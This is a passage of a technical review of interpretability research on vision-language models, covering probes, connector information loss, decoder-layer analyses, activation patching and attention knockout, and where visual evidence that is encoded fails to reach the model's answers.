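A probe can decode the right answer from a signal that doesn't come from the visual detail in question, which can make a model seem to have knowledge it isn't using. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this in one of the same models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with questions about where one object was relative to another. For above and below, a linear probe at the position that produces the answer was right 94.1% of the time, against 58.5% for the model, and amplifying the signal raised the model's accuracy by 21 points. But the signal reflected the model's habit of answering "above", not the content of the image. When a grey blank replaced the image, the model's accuracy was almost unchanged at 59.6%, and the same amplification still added 19 points.

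VELens has some protection against this because its attribute probe reads image tokens, which come before the question and can't reflect a habit triggered by the question's wording. An association between objects and colours could still affect the probe through the image. For example, if the tokens for a banana in deep shadow identify it as a banana but carry almost nothing about its actual colour, "yellow" may still outrank the other colours. Testing with noise in the box doesn't rule this out, because the noise degrades the banana along with its colour. The probe may therefore give fewer false alarms on noisy images than on clear photographs of objects whose colour the model failed to encode. However, a model that shares the association will often answer "yellow", leaving no error to classify.

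The annotations may also inflate the count of utilisation failures. To get short lists of options, Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's detailed labels, so that octagonal, diamond-shaped and spiky objects all became "triangular" and cylindrical ones became "curved". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong, because the expected answer is "triangular". The probe can learn this convention from labelled examples, but the model is given only the list of words. If the probe detects "triangular" in such a case, the error counts as a utilisation failure, even though the decoder may have used the shape correctly.

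The probe's largest advantage over the decoder is an annotator's box marking which image tokens cover the traffic light. The decoder has to find those tokens among hundreds. This difference is fair for defining μ, which concerns whether the evidence is present at all, but it means that "encoded but not used" includes failures to find the traffic light as well as failures to use its colour.

The paper also covers only two older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and only questions about a single named object. Its appendix explains why other questions need a different probe. Evidence that an image contains a cat and a dog does not establish that the cat is on the left, and counting cars requires telling them apart. If the question is which company made a car, an error may reflect missing knowledge, so the remaining share, 1 − μ, would no longer measure representation failures.

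μ is the share of errors that are utilisation failures, so it does not measure the quality of the image encoder by itself. LLaVA answered 39.2% of these questions wrongly, and an estimated 15.6% of those errors were representation failures, where the evidence was not encoded. That is about 6% of all questions. If a better decoder corrected half of the utilisation failures and the encoder stayed the same, about 42 utilisation failures and 16 representation failures would remain out of every 100 original errors, and μ would fall from 84% to 72%. Larger and newer models may well have a different mix of failures.

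### Readable and usable information

Behind these objections is a question of what it means for a vector to "contain" the answer. By the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, an encrypted message contains as much about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on who is reading. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader. Define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average value of −log f(Y | X) that any predictor f in V can achieve, where f(Y | X) is the probability it gives to the true answer Y after seeing X. Let H_V(Y) be the same quantity without X. The usable information is

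I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

For example, if a lamp is equally likely to be red or green, the uncertainty without the image is 1 bit. If the best predictor in V is 90% sure each time and right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the vectors give that predictor 0.53 bits of usable information. A different predictor might get nothing from the same vectors. Processing can also increase usable information, as decryption does, but it can never increase mutual information. A colour that becomes readable only in a late layer of the decoder may therefore have been present in earlier layers.

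VELens shows only that a logistic regression can recover the correct attribute from vocabulary ranks averaged over a box that a person drew. The rest of the decoder has fixed weights and isn't given the box, so it may be unable to use the same evidence. It may also use evidence that the regression can't detect.

VELens has little room to learn the task itself, because it learns only one weight per layer plus a constant, a few dozen numbers in all. A version shared across attribute values also worked on values left out of training. However, a result from Hewitt and Liang complicates comparisons between probe scores. In the text model ELMo, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly better than probes on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but they were also better at memorising random labels, so their selectivity was lower, at 26.0 against 31.4. Probe scores can therefore differ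 between two representations for reasons unrelated to the property of interest. This may also apply to the 84.4% for LLaVA and the 70.0% for Qwen. The probe is less accurate on Qwen, so part of the difference may come from how well this method can read Qwen's vectors, and the figures don't show that Qwen fails to encode attributes more often than LLaVA.

A model may not use a property even when a probe can read it and the model could use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation. The experiments in the review give mixed evidence about how serious it is. In one, researchers used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model then did better on sentences that test agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. In another, researchers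 repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and removed whatever the probes found. Removing a property that was easy to read did not always do much harm. Belinkov concludes that researchers have to intervene in a model to study what it uses. The attention experiment does intervene, but it changes how the decoder reads the whole box, not the particular signal that VELens detects.

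### Estimates without an annotated box

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the correct answer at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce it. They used edited pictures of familiar things, such as an ostrich with three legs. When asked how many legs the animal has, the models usually give the familiar number, two. The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, at every decoder layer to read the count from the last prompt position. For each error in which the model had given the familiar number, they looked for an intermediate layer where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples and gave the true count a probability above 50%. They found such a layer for 49.8% of these errors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

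These figures are lower than the 70.0% that VELens gives for the 7B model, but they count a different kind of error, so the difference between them is not meaningful. They avoid two of the objections above, because the probe gets no box and the familiar association works against the correct answer. A probe that guessed from "ostrich" would wrongly predict two. The figures have their own bias, since an error qualifies if any one of many layers passes the test.

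A third estimate may be too high because of how it was measured. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) applied the logit lens at the last text position to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. It counted an error as encoded if the correct answer was the top word in at least one of a range of middle layers. That held for 74.5% of errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% in InternVL3-8B. However, the middle layers showed the correct answer for 95–100% of wrong "no" answers and fewer than 5% of wrong "yes" answers. Middle layers that lean towards "yes" whatever the picture contains would produce almost exactly this pattern. Qwen's 91.0% may therefore reflect little more than the fact that most of its errors on this test are wrong "no" answers.

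*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026; a different Zhang) shows most clearly how much annotated locations can add to an estimate. Models had to match a marked item in one image with one of four candidates in another. The study compared privileged probes, which are given the locations, with input-matched probes, which see only the position from which the model answers. When the items were copies of the same squiggle, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, the input-matched probe 64% and the privileged probe 100%. The privileged probe was already near its ceiling at the encoder's output, because the copies are identical pixel for pixel and comparing their vectors amounts to comparing the inputs. More than half of the apparent 59-point gap between the model and the privileged probe therefore came from giving the probe the locations, and even the signal behind the input-matched probe's 64% was not on the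 path to the model's output.

On photographs, where the task was to match corresponding points on two different objects of the same kind, the input-matched probe scored 43.3%, no better than the model's 43.8%. The privileged probe scored 16.3 points higher than the input-matched one. For these errors, the evidence was in the image tokens, as it was for most of the wrong colours and materials in VELens, but it had not reached the position from which the model answers.

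## What happens to image information in the connector and inside the language model?

Image information leaves the encoder and passes through the connector and then dozens of decoder layers before it reaches the position from which the model answers. Along the way, it can disappear or change into a form that later layers can't use. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chandhok and colleagues' probes for breed scored only four points lower on the connector's output than on the encoder's. But breed shows across a large part of the picture, so a connector could preserve it while losing one digit on a sign.

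### Comparing vectors before and after the connector

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured what the connectors of three VLMs do to the encoder's vectors. For each image x in a collection, they found the k most similar images using the encoder's vectors, then again using the connector's output, and computed the overlap:

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k.

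If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, R is 0.67. A second measure uses a network f, trained to reconstruct the encoder's vector v at each patch from the connector's output C. The squared distance between v and its reconstruction, ‖v − f(C)‖², is high where the original vector is hard to recover.

| | LLaVA-7B | Idefics2-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors per image, before → after | 576 → 576 | 576 → 64 | 576 → 144 |
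| Average neighbour overlap, bird photographs | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Same species among the five nearest images, before → after (%) | 21.8 → 17.2 | 30.8 → 25.3 | 11.7 → 26.4 |
| Reconstruction error, COCO photographs | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |
| Rank correlation of error with caption quality, COCO | −0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |

Overlap can be low even when no information is lost, because a fully reversible transformation could reorder every neighbour. Qwen's connector changes more than nine tenths of the neighbours, yet searches for the same bird species succeed more than twice as often afterwards. In LLaVA and Idefics2 the searches get worse by about a fifth, so species are harder to tell apart by distance, but a decoder doesn't have to rely on distance.

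Reconstruction comes closer to measuring loss, but the result depends on the reconstruction network. Li and colleagues used a small three-layer network for LLaVA and large transformers for the other two models, whose connectors change the number of vectors. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA with the same connector, the error on one set of photographs rose from 0.050 to 0.237. Part of the gap between LLaVA and the other models may therefore come from the choice of network. They also scaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation. If the errors are averages per number, a network that always guessed the mean would score about 1, so the reconstruction network for Qwen may have learned almost nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate loss in the connector from the limits of their reconstruction networks.

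To test whether the loss predicts wrong answers, they used VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer. In LLaVA, higher error inside that region went with lower accuracy, while higher error elsewhere went with higher accuracy. In one case, LLaVA answered "18" to the question "What is the fifth number?", and patches over the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten with the highest error. In Idefics2, higher error anywhere in the image went with lower accuracy, and in Qwen there was no clear relationship.

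LLaVA's pattern is the best evidence that its connector causes some errors, because a simply blurred photograph should show high reconstruction loss everywhere. However, small print could be hard to reconstruct and hard to read without one causing the other. The paper's abstract says areas of high loss "reliably" predict where models struggle, which is too strong for correlations as small as the −0.08 for LLaVA's captions. These correlations describe a tendency over thousands of images and are little help in diagnosing a single wrong answer.

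### What the language model receives

*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) finds that training the connector alone, the usual first stage, mainly fits the image features to the language model's input range and teaches little fine-grained meaning, which has to come from the encoder.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared each image token from the connector with the decoder's input embeddings for the words in its vocabulary, unlike the logit lens, which uses the decoder's output side. About 40% of the image tokens were nearly the same for every picture. Some of these attract a lot of attention without carrying content, and removing them barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score (52.7 before, 52.8 after). A high reconstruction error on such a token would be harmless.

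The other 60% held a lot of information. When the researchers fitted an object or a piece of text into a single patch, its token could carry the object's identity, colour and shape, or the printed characters. Skipping the decoder's processing of the image tokens made little difference on most standard tasks, but results worsened on a small group of tasks that depend heavily on vision. The connector's output is therefore already usable for many ordinary questions.

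### Image tokens across the decoder layers

At each layer, the decoder computes two vectors from each image token, a key and a value. When a text position attends to the token, the key determines how much weight the token gets, and the value is the content that the text position receives. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tests the values because all image information that reaches the text positions passes through them. Its main model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, has four sets of keys and values in each of its 28 layers.

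They used six tasks, most of which needed no training. To find the dog in a picture, for example, they ran the word "dog" through the decoder and selected the patches whose values best matched the resulting vector. To match points between two pictures, they looked for the patch with the most similar value. Higher scores are better in the table below.

| Task | Connector output | Best decoder values | Original encoder |
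|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from the background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Finding the same kind of object in several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Finding a named class of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Finding an object from a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points between images | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following objects through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The decoder's best values score higher than the connector's output on every task, so the decoder seems to refine what it receives. However, the comparison favours the decoder because its score is the highest among 112 sets of values. The same encoder before any multimodal training (last column) also scores higher than the connector's output on every task, but this difference can't be attributed to the connector alone because multimodal training also changed the encoder.

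Averaged over the four segmentation tasks (the first four rows), performance rises through roughly the first half of the layers, peaks at layers 14 and 15, and then falls steeply. On the two tasks that compare image values with words, it rises steadily until layer 17 or 18. On the other two, it starts high, drops over the first ten layers and recovers by about layer 17. Some of the average rise may therefore come from image values becoming easier to compare with words, rather than separating objects better. The late fall need not cause errors, because text positions can take up image information before then.

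Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, averaged all the image tokens at each layer and trained linear probes to recognise bird species and other classes. In every model they tested, the probes did worse in the middle layers than on the decoder's input. This decline contrasts with the rise that Liu and colleagues found. Patches from different objects also became more alike, and did so faster than patches from the same object.

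The two results can both be true. Wang and colleagues averaged over the whole image, which can hide what individual patches contain, while Liu and colleagues kept the patches separate and chose the best of many sets of values. A lower probe score also does not imply worse answers. Wang and colleagues regard the decline as sacrificing visual detail for language, but in their own measurements during training, the model answered visual questions better as the probe got worse. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) gives one reason: information that a linear probe can't read from the image tokens may become readable at the final token, after the decoder has transformed it.

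### Image information that makes answers worse

Liu and colleagues also found that 42 of the 112 sets of keys barely changed across 1,000 photographs. With such keys, the weight an image token gets hardly depends on what the token shows. Of these 42 sets, 20 were in the first eight layers, 8 in the next ten and 14 in the last ten.

The researchers then stopped text positions from attending to the image through the 14 late sets. On POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, LLaVA-OneVision's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking the same number of late keys that did vary with the image lowered it to 77.4. Blocking the constant keys in the early layers lowered it to 65.1, so those keys are useful. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same pattern, and blocking the constant keys in its late layers raised its score from 87.9 to 89.2.

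Liu and colleagues conclude that the late constant keys introduce artefacts instead of useful image content. The control supports this, but the gains are all on yes-or-no questions. The intervention could have changed the model's tendency to answer "yes", and F1 alone doesn't rule that out.

The same paper estimates how much usable information never reaches the answer. In a test of artistic style, the model chose which of two pictures matched a third. It was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Choosing the picture with the more similar average values would have been right 81.1% of the time. In 33.3% of questions, the values gave the right answer and the model gave the wrong one. Guessing would have produced this mismatch in about 23% of questions, so the 33.3% overstates the unused information. Even so, the style was clearly present in the decoder.

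### When the decoder makes up for weak features

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, damaged the encoder's features on purpose to see how much the decoder could repair. They used 2,840 marked body parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch of ear is hard to identify without the rest of the cat, so the task depends on context. At each decoder layer they applied the logit lens to the patches over the part and computed

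r = 1 − log(rank of "ear") / log(size of the vocabulary),

keeping the best patch. A score of 1 means that "ear" is the top word. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.8 means about eighth place.

The researchers then cut the attention between the part and the rest of the image. With nothing cut, the 7B and 13B LLaVA models scored about 0.8 or higher. Cutting attention only in the decoder lowered the scores slightly, so the encoder normally supplies the context already. Cutting it in both components caused a large drop. Cutting it only in the encoder avoided most of that drop, because the decoder rebuilt the missing context from the other image tokens.

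How much the decoder repaired depended on its size and on which encoder layers lost their attention. LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered fully when only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers lost attention, but the 7B models did not. Removing attention from the last 18 layers was almost as damaging as removing it from all 24. Takishita and colleagues infer that the first six layers extract visual features that the decoder can't replace. But keeping attention in those six layers alone hardly helped, so the result is at least as much evidence that the middle layers matter.

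The experiment also isolates only one region at a time, so the decoder can still use normal encoder features from the rest of the cat. It therefore does not show that a strong decoder could make up for an encoder that is weak everywhere.

Repair also takes up decoder layers. In the 13B model, the score normally jumps after about 20% and 40% of the decoder's layers, but these jumps came in later layers as the researchers cut attention in more of the encoder.

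### Recognising a pictured entity too late

A delay matters when the model has to do more than recognise what is in the image. For example, if a model is shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, it has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) isolated the second step. The researchers kept a question only if the model could name the pictured entity, could answer when the text also named it, and could not answer from an uninformative image. Seven VLMs answered 84.70% of questions correctly when the text named the entity and the image was uninformative, but 42.05% when they had to rely on the picture. The gap was largest for sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", where accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28% even though the models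 could name the digit.

The selection exaggerates the gap somewhat. It kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with both the name and the picture, which included some lucky answers, so any change of condition would lower the score. Replacing the picture with an uninformative one lowered it by about 15 points, while removing the name lowered it by about 58, which is too much for the selection alone to explain.

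Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found a less uniform gap in 14 VLMs. Eleven did worse with images, but some differences were only a few percentage points on 1,000 questions. The researchers also discarded questions on which the model misidentified the entity. If a VLM was built on a separate language model, they gave the text version of each question to that original model. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

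| Model | Entity named in text | Entity shown in image | Image, with reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 46 |

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the large losses to timing. In a text-only model, early layers retrieve facts at the positions of the entity's name. In the LLaVA models, they argue, the glacier becomes recognisable only in the middle layers, after the layers that retrieve facts. In support of this, linear probes on the question's words identified the pictured entity poorly in LLaVA's early layers and much better from the middle layers onward, but did well at every layer of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers trained these probes on only about ten images per entity, so the low early scores may partly reflect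 a lack of training data.

They also tried to repair the failure directly. They took the outputs of the small per-position networks in the text-only model's early layers, recorded where it had read the entity's name, and inserted them into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of a set of errors, compared with 16% when they inserted the same vectors at random positions. However, the inserted vectors may already contain the retrieved fact, and the method chose the position that most favoured the text model's answer. The result shows that supplying the missing content helps, but not that the content originally came too late.

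The researchers tested the timing theory more directly by copying image tokens from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the retrieving layers could process them. This corrected only 13% of errors, fewer than the random insertions did, so lateness can't fully explain the errors. The later image tokens may still not resemble a written name closely enough for the early layers to use them.

Prompting the model to reason before answering lets it write down the name and then work from text. This closed more than half of LLaVA-1.5-13B's gap and all of Pixtral-12B's. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had almost no gap, also gained 15 points, so reasoning also helps in other ways.

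### Coordinates in a scatter plot

VLMs show a similar break between stages on chart questions that require no outside knowledge. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) made 768 simple scatter plots with 1 to 16 coloured shapes and asked three VLMs about counts, positions, distances, extremes and means. All three models always counted correctly when a plot had one shape and never did when it had 16.

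Linear probes recovered each shape's coordinates from the encoders of all three models with 100% accuracy, even for combinations of x and y that the researchers had left out of training. Inside the decoder the models differed:

- **LLaVA-OneVision-7B:** probe accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover. The model listed at most 60% of coordinates correctly, and about 20% in crowded plots.
- **InternVL3-14B:** probe accuracy stayed fairly high, and the model listed coordinates almost perfectly.
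- **Llama-3.2-11B:** probe accuracy rose gradually but never reached the encoder's level. The model's own lists fell from 91% correct in the simplest plots to 20% in crowded ones.

Giving LLaVA-OneVision and Llama the correct coordinates as text substantially improved their answers. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore place the main fault in the handoff from vision to language rather than in the encoder or the arithmetic. The match between the probes and the models' own lists makes this conclusion more convincing than if it rested only on a gap between an encoder probe and an answer. However, each probe had learned to find one particular shape, an advantage the decoder lacks.

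The handoff does not explain every chart error. On questions about the overall pattern of 16 to 128 points, such as the strength of a correlation, all three models did worse when given the correct coordinates. Long lists of numbers are evidently a poor basis for such judgements. Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples raised average accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 78% and 86%. The researchers take the remaining errors as a sign of architectural limits, but such large gains mean that much of the original problem was in what the models had learned.

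### Which faults belong to the connector

A connector is at fault if its input contains the evidence but no decoder could recover that evidence from its output. Li and colleagues' results for LLaVA and Idefics2 are consistent with some loss of this kind, most plausibly where Idefics2 compresses 576 vectors into 64. However, none of the experiments establishes that such a loss caused a particular error. The constant late keys and the failure to use information about artistic style arise after the connector, so they are faults in the decoder.

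Late recognition involves both the connector and the decoder. The decoder fails at retrieval, but the vectors it receives from the connector are unlike those of a written name. Using a connector does not make this failure inevitable. Qwen2.5-VL also uses one and has almost no gap, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to its far larger multimodal training.

For the scatter plots, "handoff" covers both the connector and the decoder's first layers. Tartaglini and colleagues probed the encoder and the decoder but not the connector's output. In LLaVA-OneVision, probing that output could show whether the coordinates were already harder to read before they reached the decoder. In Llama-3.2, the image vectors never join the text sequence, so the decoder probes measure how much image information the text positions have received through cross-attention. A low score on those probes means fusion has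 failed, even if the connector preserved every coordinate.

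## How do interventions find the computation that fails?

Researchers test whether the vectors that a probe can read also influence the answer by changing them partway through a run, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the answer changes. The two most common methods are activation patching, which copies vectors from one run into another, and attention knockout, which stops some positions from attending to others.

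### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as a sequence of three runs. For the traffic light, an investigator would need two photographs that differ only in the colour of the lamp, and would ask the same question about both:

1. Run the model on the photograph with the red light and save its internal vectors.
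2. Run it on the photograph with the green light and record the answer.
3. Run it on the green light again, but at one layer overwrite some of the vectors, such as the image tokens over the lamp, with the saved ones. Then let the later layers continue.

If the third run produces "red", the copied vectors were enough to change the answer from that layer onward. Repeating the third step at other layers and positions shows where the colour is at each depth. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect as

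R = (P_patched − P_green) / (P_red − P_green),

where each P is the probability of answering "red" in the patched run, the ordinary green-light run or the red-light run. If the probabilities are 0.46, 0.02 and 0.90, R is 0.5, so the patch did half as much as changing the photograph.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying good vectors into a bad run tests whether they are sufficient to restore an answer, while copying bad vectors into a good run tests whether the originals were necessary. Suppose the colour reaches the answer by two routes and either one is enough. Spoiling one route in a good run then leaves the answer unchanged, although repairing either route in a bad run restores it. If the model needs both routes, spoiling either one in a good run breaks the answer, but repairing only one in a bad run does not restore it.

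### Attention knockout

In attention knockout, researchers block attention between chosen positions by adding −∞ to the raw attention scores, as the causal mask does. The remaining positions receive the lost weight. The researchers then compare accuracy with and without the block.

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count coloured objects. When the model answered directly, blocking attention to the image from the positions that generate the answer did not lower accuracy, as long as the question tokens had been able to attend to the image. When the model reasoned step by step first, the same block lowered accuracy, but only slightly if it started after 64 tokens of reasoning. They warn that unchanged accuracy doesn't show that image information is absent or unused, because the information may reach the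 answer another way.

Abhinandan and colleagues describe one such detour in their experiments on prompt order. They stopped the answer position from attending to the question, but the punctuation and instruction tokens in between could still attend to the question and pass its content to the answer position. Their knockout therefore measures only what the direct connection adds.

### A route the model uses but does not need

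Salazar and colleagues applied both methods to Qwen3-VL-4B. In the patching test, they replaced the vectors of all ordinary text tokens, at every layer, with vectors from a run on a different image. The text positions then carried one answer and the image tokens another. These are the results for photographs:

| Task | Answers that follow the patched text tokens (%) | Accuracy change when the final token can't attend to the image (points) | Accuracy change when other text tokens can't (points) |
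|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of one object | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When the model names an object, the answer almost always follows the image tokens, so information seems to pass directly from them to the final token. Yet blocking that path does no harm, and Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model then falls back on the text tokens. When they gave the model an image of pure noise but inserted the text-token vectors from a run on the real photograph, it still chose the right object in 81.9% of cases.

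This could explain part of the disagreement over whether image information passes through the question tokens, since several of the conflicting studies used knockouts. The route also depends on the prompt, as object naming shifted towards the text route when the prompt listed the possible answers.

The object-naming results could have another explanation. Salazar and colleagues excluded special tokens, such as those that mark whose turn it is, from both groups. If information passed from the image to those tokens and then to the final token, it would produce the same results without any change of route. The patching figure is also based on only 61 pairs of photographs.

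### Vectors that never occur in normal use

An intervention can put a model into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal vectors for some class all lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, and both (r, 0) and (0, r) are normal. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it lies r√2 from the centre.

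Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common types of intervention. A departure v is harmless if it does not affect the later layers, so that f(h + v) = f(h) for every normal vector h. But a departure can also activate pathways that are inactive on normal inputs, and these pathways may even produce the answer the investigator predicted.

Adding noise to a model's inputs can distort which components seem important. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds strong random noise to all image tokens, then restores one component at a time to see how much of the correct answer returns. Zhang and Nanda tested this kind of noise in the text model GPT-2 XL, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The layers that seemed most important stood out two to five times as much with noise as when the researchers replaced the subject with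 another landmark. They recommend replacement because both prompts are then ordinary text. The equivalent in a VLM is to use a second real photograph. Liao and colleagues used grey blanks to test whether answers depend on the image. They reached the same conclusions with four other replacements, including real photographs that didn't match the question.

### What the contrast leaves out

Patching finds only components that treat the two inputs differently. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, copying vectors from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the sentence locates where it processes the language. Pairing a red traffic light with a green one would show where the model handles colour, but could miss the heads that find the traffic light, because they do the same work in both runs. This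 pair might therefore not expose an error caused by reading the wrong lamp.

The result also depends on which positions the researchers patch. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed models objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and copied in vectors from a picture of the normal object. Patching only the last position, a common choice in text models, changed the answer to the usual colour in 0–1% of cases, and patching only the text tokens did so in 0–2%. Patching only the image tokens did so in 51–84%, depending on the model. So at the layers tested, the image tokens still determined the colour in the answer.

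Nooralahzadeh and colleagues put more weight on patching the whole sequence, which changed 60–84% of answers. This result doesn't locate the failure because, if the question is the same, replacing every vector at one layer makes the rest of the run identical to the run on the normal picture.

An unsuitable contrast can also make a null result look more informative than it is. *Encoded but Disconnected* found the correct yes-or-no answer in the middle layers of most errors. Zhang patched those layers to test whether that answer had any effect. Patching any single layer and position corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3-8B. Zhang concludes that the middle-layer answer does not drive the output.

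However, the donor pictures always had the opposite correct answer. To correct a wrong "no", Zhang inserted vectors from a picture for which "no" was right, so that the donor could not simply impose its own answer. But any influence from these vectors would normally push the model towards "no", so the failure to produce "yes" is expected whether or not the middle-layer signal matters.

One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception. (A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer.) Patching it corrected 32% of errors in a follow-up sample, compared with 14% for a random vector of the same size, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

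### Parts that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knock out one attention layer of a text model, another layer increases its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70% of the lost effect in that study. A knockout can therefore make an important component look minor.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this compensation is already present in the intact model. They studied how four text models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers varied that signal by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Over this range, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

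E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

A component with a negative γ_r opposes the main signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal in this way.

For example, suppose a neuron adds 5 units to the score of the correct answer, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Deleting the neuron also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by only 3, even though no backup has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words for true and false, so the high share of counterweights may not hold across a whole model.

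### Comparing two images inside the decoder

*Seen but Unsaid*, by a different Zhang, combines probes, knockouts and training to locate one type of failure. Its task, matching a marked item in one image with one of four candidates in another, has three versions:

- **Exact copies:** both images contain the same four shapes, either squiggles or familiar outlines, in different positions.
- **Same scene:** the model matches a point between two views of one scene.
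- **Semantic matches:** the model matches corresponding parts of two different objects of the same kind.

These two-image comparison tasks narrow the search because the encoder processes each image separately. Zhang verified this for Qwen3-VL-8B by changing the first image and finding that the encoder's output for the second stayed the same. The comparison must therefore happen inside the decoder. There, the causal mask lets tokens of the second image attend to the first but not the reverse, so the comparison must happen at the second image's tokens or at later positions.

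### Four readouts

Zhang measured what was available in four ways. The first is ordinary accuracy. The second, calibrated accuracy, corrects for a model that favours certain letters. If ℓ is the list of log-probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D, calibration fits a matrix W and a vector b on separate development questions and predicts the answer from

p = softmax(Wℓ + b),

where softmax turns the four resulting scores into probabilities. This uses only information already in the output.

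The other two are the input-matched probe at the answer position and the privileged probe at the annotated locations. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in per cent, and guessing would score 25. The figures marked "about" are calculated from published differences.

| Readout | Exact copies (squiggles) | Same scene | Semantic matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Calibrated accuracy | about 43 | 77.8 | 46.0 |
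| Input-matched probe | 64 | 80.4 | 43.3 |
| Privileged probe | 100 | about 86 | about 60 |

Each step down the table suggests a different fault. If calibration closes the gap between the answers and the input-matched probe, the output was only skewed. Calibration closed this gap for familiar outlines in Qwen3-VL-2B, but in the 8B model it left gaps of 21 points for squiggles and 19 for familiar outlines. If only the privileged probe does well, the evidence is in the image tokens but may not have reached the answer position.

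The comparison also tests an earlier explanation. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concluded that VLMs struggle when they have no name for what they see. In that study, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29.0% of squiggles correctly, while a privileged readout reached 74.2%. For familiar shapes, the readout was perfect and the model reached 97.3% when it reasoned step by step. In Zhang's tests, names raised both the model's accuracy and the input-matched probe's score, but left the gap between them almost unchanged, with a difference of 1.8 points in the 8B model. Lack of a name may make the task harder, but it doesn't explain why the model's answers are less accurate than the probe's.

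### Two points of failure

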